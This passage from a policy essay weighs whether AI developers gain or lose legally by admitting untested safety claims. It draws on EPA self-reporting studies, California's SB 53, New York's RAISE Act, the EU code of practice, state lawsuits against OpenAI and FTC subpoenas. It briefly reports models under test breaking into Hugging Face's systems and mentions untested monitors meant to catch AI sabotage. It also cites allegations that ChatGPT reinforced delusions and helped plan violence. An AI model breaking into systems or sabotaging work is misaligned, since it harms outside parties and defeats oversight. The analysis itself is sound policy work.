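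The fall in inspections in the first row shows only that regulators trusted these facilities more. If the facilities had gone on polluting as before, their confessions would have misled the inspectors. The second row, on accidental releases, suggests that the trust was deserved. Releases are better evidence than violations, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even at a factory that has not changed. A release, such as a leak from a ruptured tank, appears in a national inventory whether or not an inspector visits. Facilities write those reports themselves, so the measure still depends on their honesty.

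Matching can't rule out that managers who reported themselves were already planning to improve, so self-reporting itself may not make a factory cleaner. A self-report would still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, because it would help identify the factories that will pollute less.

Regulators also seem to have trusted the right facilities. They reduced their visits to those with clean records. Facilities with past violations showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not detectably change how often they visited them. *Should you turn yourself in?* (Stafford, 2007) found that self-reporting also lowered the chance of a later inspection in hazardous waste enforcement, but the reduction was smaller for facilities with good records, perhaps because they were already inspected less often.

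EPA staff disagreed about what a self-report meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat a self-report as a "red flag". Officially, the EPA did not promise fewer inspections, though it said it might give lower priority to facilities known to audit themselves. Like the second inspector, METR's reviewers inferred from Anthropic's flawed experiments that there were probably other mistakes, so the disagreement is probably not limited to pollution.

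The result has limits even within pollution control. Toffel and Short (2007) review earlier research in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* in which companies were most likely to report their own violations when they feared getting caught. They also cite Pfaff and Sanchirico, who suggest that companies do not use the policy for significant violations because it offers them a bad deal. Regulators may therefore have been rewarding companies for admitting small problems that someone might soon have found.

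An AI developer that admits a gap also does less than these factories did. The factories had to fix the violation by a deadline, so regulators were rewarding them for fixing the problem as well as for admitting it. An AI developer would do the equivalent if it admitted that nobody had tested its monitoring, then tested it with staged sabotage within two months. Regulators could also check a factory's admission against years of inspections, whereas few AI developers have an official safety record of any length.

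### What AI laws require developers to write

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed American law on frontier AI. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. They must also send a state agency assessments of the risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

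California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to list their untested claims. A developer must report the results of its assessments, but it doesn't have to say which steps in its reasoning are based on tests. It must disclose any outside evaluators it uses, but it doesn't have to hire any. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, would have required third parties to judge safety. They think the legislature kept the claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying them.

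In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act that closely tracks the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every frontier developer, large or small, must publish with a new model. The list includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but no test results. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

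Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those auditors could check a developer's admitted gaps against its test records.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to admit gaps. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In it, they must explain their uncertainty and assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If no independent evaluator took part, they must justify that.

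The full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The developer therefore risks less by admitting gaps, but the admission does nothing for its reputation among outside researchers, who may never see it.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. *Materially* means that the error has to matter. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the law's exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". New York's ban has a similar exception, according to *New York S 8828*.

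The developer has to meet both halves of the exception. Suppose it writes that its monitoring catches sabotage, although nobody has tested this. If its staff sincerely believe the claim, that would satisfy the first half. But a court could still find it unreasonable to state the claim as fact when the only evidence was a year without alarms. Courts have had little time to interpret the law, so the following table is only one plausible reading.

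| What the developer publishes | Likely exposure under the ban |
|---|---|
| "Our monitoring catches sabotage." | High, because readers will assume there was a test |
| "We believe our monitoring would catch sabotage." | Lower, but readers may still assume the belief rests on a test |
| "Nobody has tested whether our monitoring would catch sabotage." | Low if true, high if the developer ran a test and the monitoring failed |
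| Nothing about monitoring | Low, unless the omission makes another statement misleading |

The second row has a parallel in securities law. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion. As an example, the court described a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Saying "we believe our monitoring works" when nobody has tried the monitoring is similar, though California's courts need not follow this reasoning for SB 53.

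Marking a claim as untested also protects a developer only on that claim. If a developer admits in an appendix that its monitoring is untested, but its summary gives a "very low" risk rating that depends on the monitoring, the summary could still mislead.

The third row applies to a developer that has hidden a failed test and calls the safeguard untested. Under SB 53 that description would be a false statement made in bad faith. The law also requires large developers to give employees a way to report violations anonymously, which makes the false statement easier to discover. The ban therefore makes a false admission riskier than a true one, which is necessary for an admission to be a credible signal. The ban doesn't stop a developer from admitting a trivial gap and keeping quiet about a serious one.

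The penalty is small, however. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while adding the good-faith exception. Large developers under the law have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

The last row shows the ban's main weakness as a way to encourage candour. The ban gives a developer a reason to replace a confident claim with an admission, but deleting the claim is even simpler. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this problem. One replied that the penalty is good on balance if developers have to disclose enough detail about catastrophic risk, and thought SB 53 probably requires this. If so, the disclosure duties matter more to candour than the ban does, because without them silence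 would be the safest choice.

### Eight states against OpenAI

Older consumer protection laws also cover what AI companies say about safety, and officials are already using them. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws.

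Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches people towards suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that "no system can be perfect". Parents cannot tell from this general disclaimer which protections the company has tested.

Florida sued first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows how prosecutors can build a case from a company's public statements. It quotes OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping with farms, car repairs and recipes "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong".

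OpenAI does disclose this elsewhere, including in a notice beneath the chat window. But a disclosure in one place may not excuse a misleading claim in another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has said since 1983 that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading advertisement. Few parents read risk reports, so a developer that admits a gap on page 140 of one and then advertises the product as safe may get little protection from the admission.

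Florida also alleges that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The alleged knowledge comes from warnings that OpenAI ignored. If a company had published the same warnings, the state would have a weaker case for concealment, but it could show that the company knew without searching internal files.

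OpenAI disputes these allegations, which concern harm to individual users more than catastrophes. The suits also involve much more money than SB 53. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A company lawyer deciding whether to approve an admission will probably worry more about suits like these than about a $1 million fine under SB 53.

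### The FTC asks for the records

At the end of September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October, the day of the eight lawsuits, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for potential violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source in *Scoop*, reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. Investigators could use all three to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

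The FTC has not announced its legal theory. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes the rules the agency could use. Admitting a gap would have a different effect under each rule.

- **Deception** covers claims and omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. An admission helps here, if consumers see it.
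- **Substantiation** requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that sells its agents as "monitored" may need evidence that the monitoring works. Writing "untested" beside the claim removes the suggestion that such evidence exists, but it also shows that the company lacked it if the sales brochure left out the warning.
- **Unfairness** concerns substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's policy on unfairness mentions sellers who withhold critical information and also sellers who fail to generate it. An admission answers the first complaint but concedes the second.

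An admission therefore protects a developer least under the unfairness rule. A business customer who learns that monitoring is untested can choose another product, but the owner of a website that the model breaks into had no such choice and probably never read the report.

According to Brinsa, officials say the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days later. Investigators learned from the disclosures what to ask for, but the two companies are also among the largest developers and might have received the first subpoenas regardless of what they published.

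Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing a CBS report, says the agency also plans to seek information from METR. Developers may admit less to their reviewers if they expect private admissions, like Anthropic's to METR about its flawed experiments, to reach a prosecutor. But the FTC can demand the developer's own copies, so withholding information from METR would not keep it from the agency for long.

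### Protection from one charge, evidence for another

Admitting that a safeguard is untested makes it harder to accuse a company of deception but easier to accuse it of knowingly taking a risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untested safeguard fails, someone is hurt, and a state sues. If the company had claimed that the safeguard worked, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing on deception and a 20 per cent chance of losing on knowingly taking a risk. If it had admitted that the safeguard was untested, those chances are 10 and 50 per cent. Losing on deception costs $10 million.

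| If the state sues | Expected cost after claiming it worked | Expected cost after admitting it was untested |
|---|---|---|
| Losing on knowledge costs $10 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| Losing on knowledge costs $30 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| The same, but investigators obtain staff emails | $21 million | $16 million |

In the first row, candour is cheaper because it mostly removes the deception charge. In the second, courts punish knowing recklessness more heavily, so bluffing is cheaper. The third row assumes that staff emails raise the bluffing company's chance of losing on the question of what it knew to 50 per cent, the same as the candid company's. Candour is cheaper again there, because the admission reveals nothing that investigators would not have found.

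Subpoenas like the FTC's should therefore make admissions safer for a company already under investigation. They help less before an investigation, when a company doesn't know whether one will ever come and may fear that admitting a gap will prompt it. The table also leaves out companies that never get sued because admitting a gap led them to close it.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed on which charge weighs more. Mock jurors have sometimes judged auditors who gave a warning more harshly and sometimes more leniently, and the SEC acted slightly more often against companies that had admitted weak controls before restating their accounts. What a company does after the admission could matter at least as much. "We have not tested this" is a fair warning in a first report. If the fourth report repeats it while the company is still selling the product, a prosecutor can present it as evidence that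 managers understood a danger and did nothing about it. That would be much harder if the company had set a date for the test and met it.

Regulators could encourage companies to admit gaps by promising leniency, as the EPA did with penalties. Toffel and Short note that the Department of Justice, the Department of Defense and the SEC also offer incentives to companies that disclose their own wrongdoing. An EPA administrator told them in 2004 that the agency "has to avoid the perception that it is picking on" companies that take part in the Audit Policy.

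No American official appears to have said anything comparable about AI developers. The FTC declined to comment beyond confirming its subpoenas. Curi reports that a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced in October that the whole industry must report and remedy incidents immediately. She mentions no reduction in penalties or scrutiny for companies that comply. The mandate covers incidents rather than untested claims, so a developer that has never tried its monitoring has nothing to report under it until something goes wrong.
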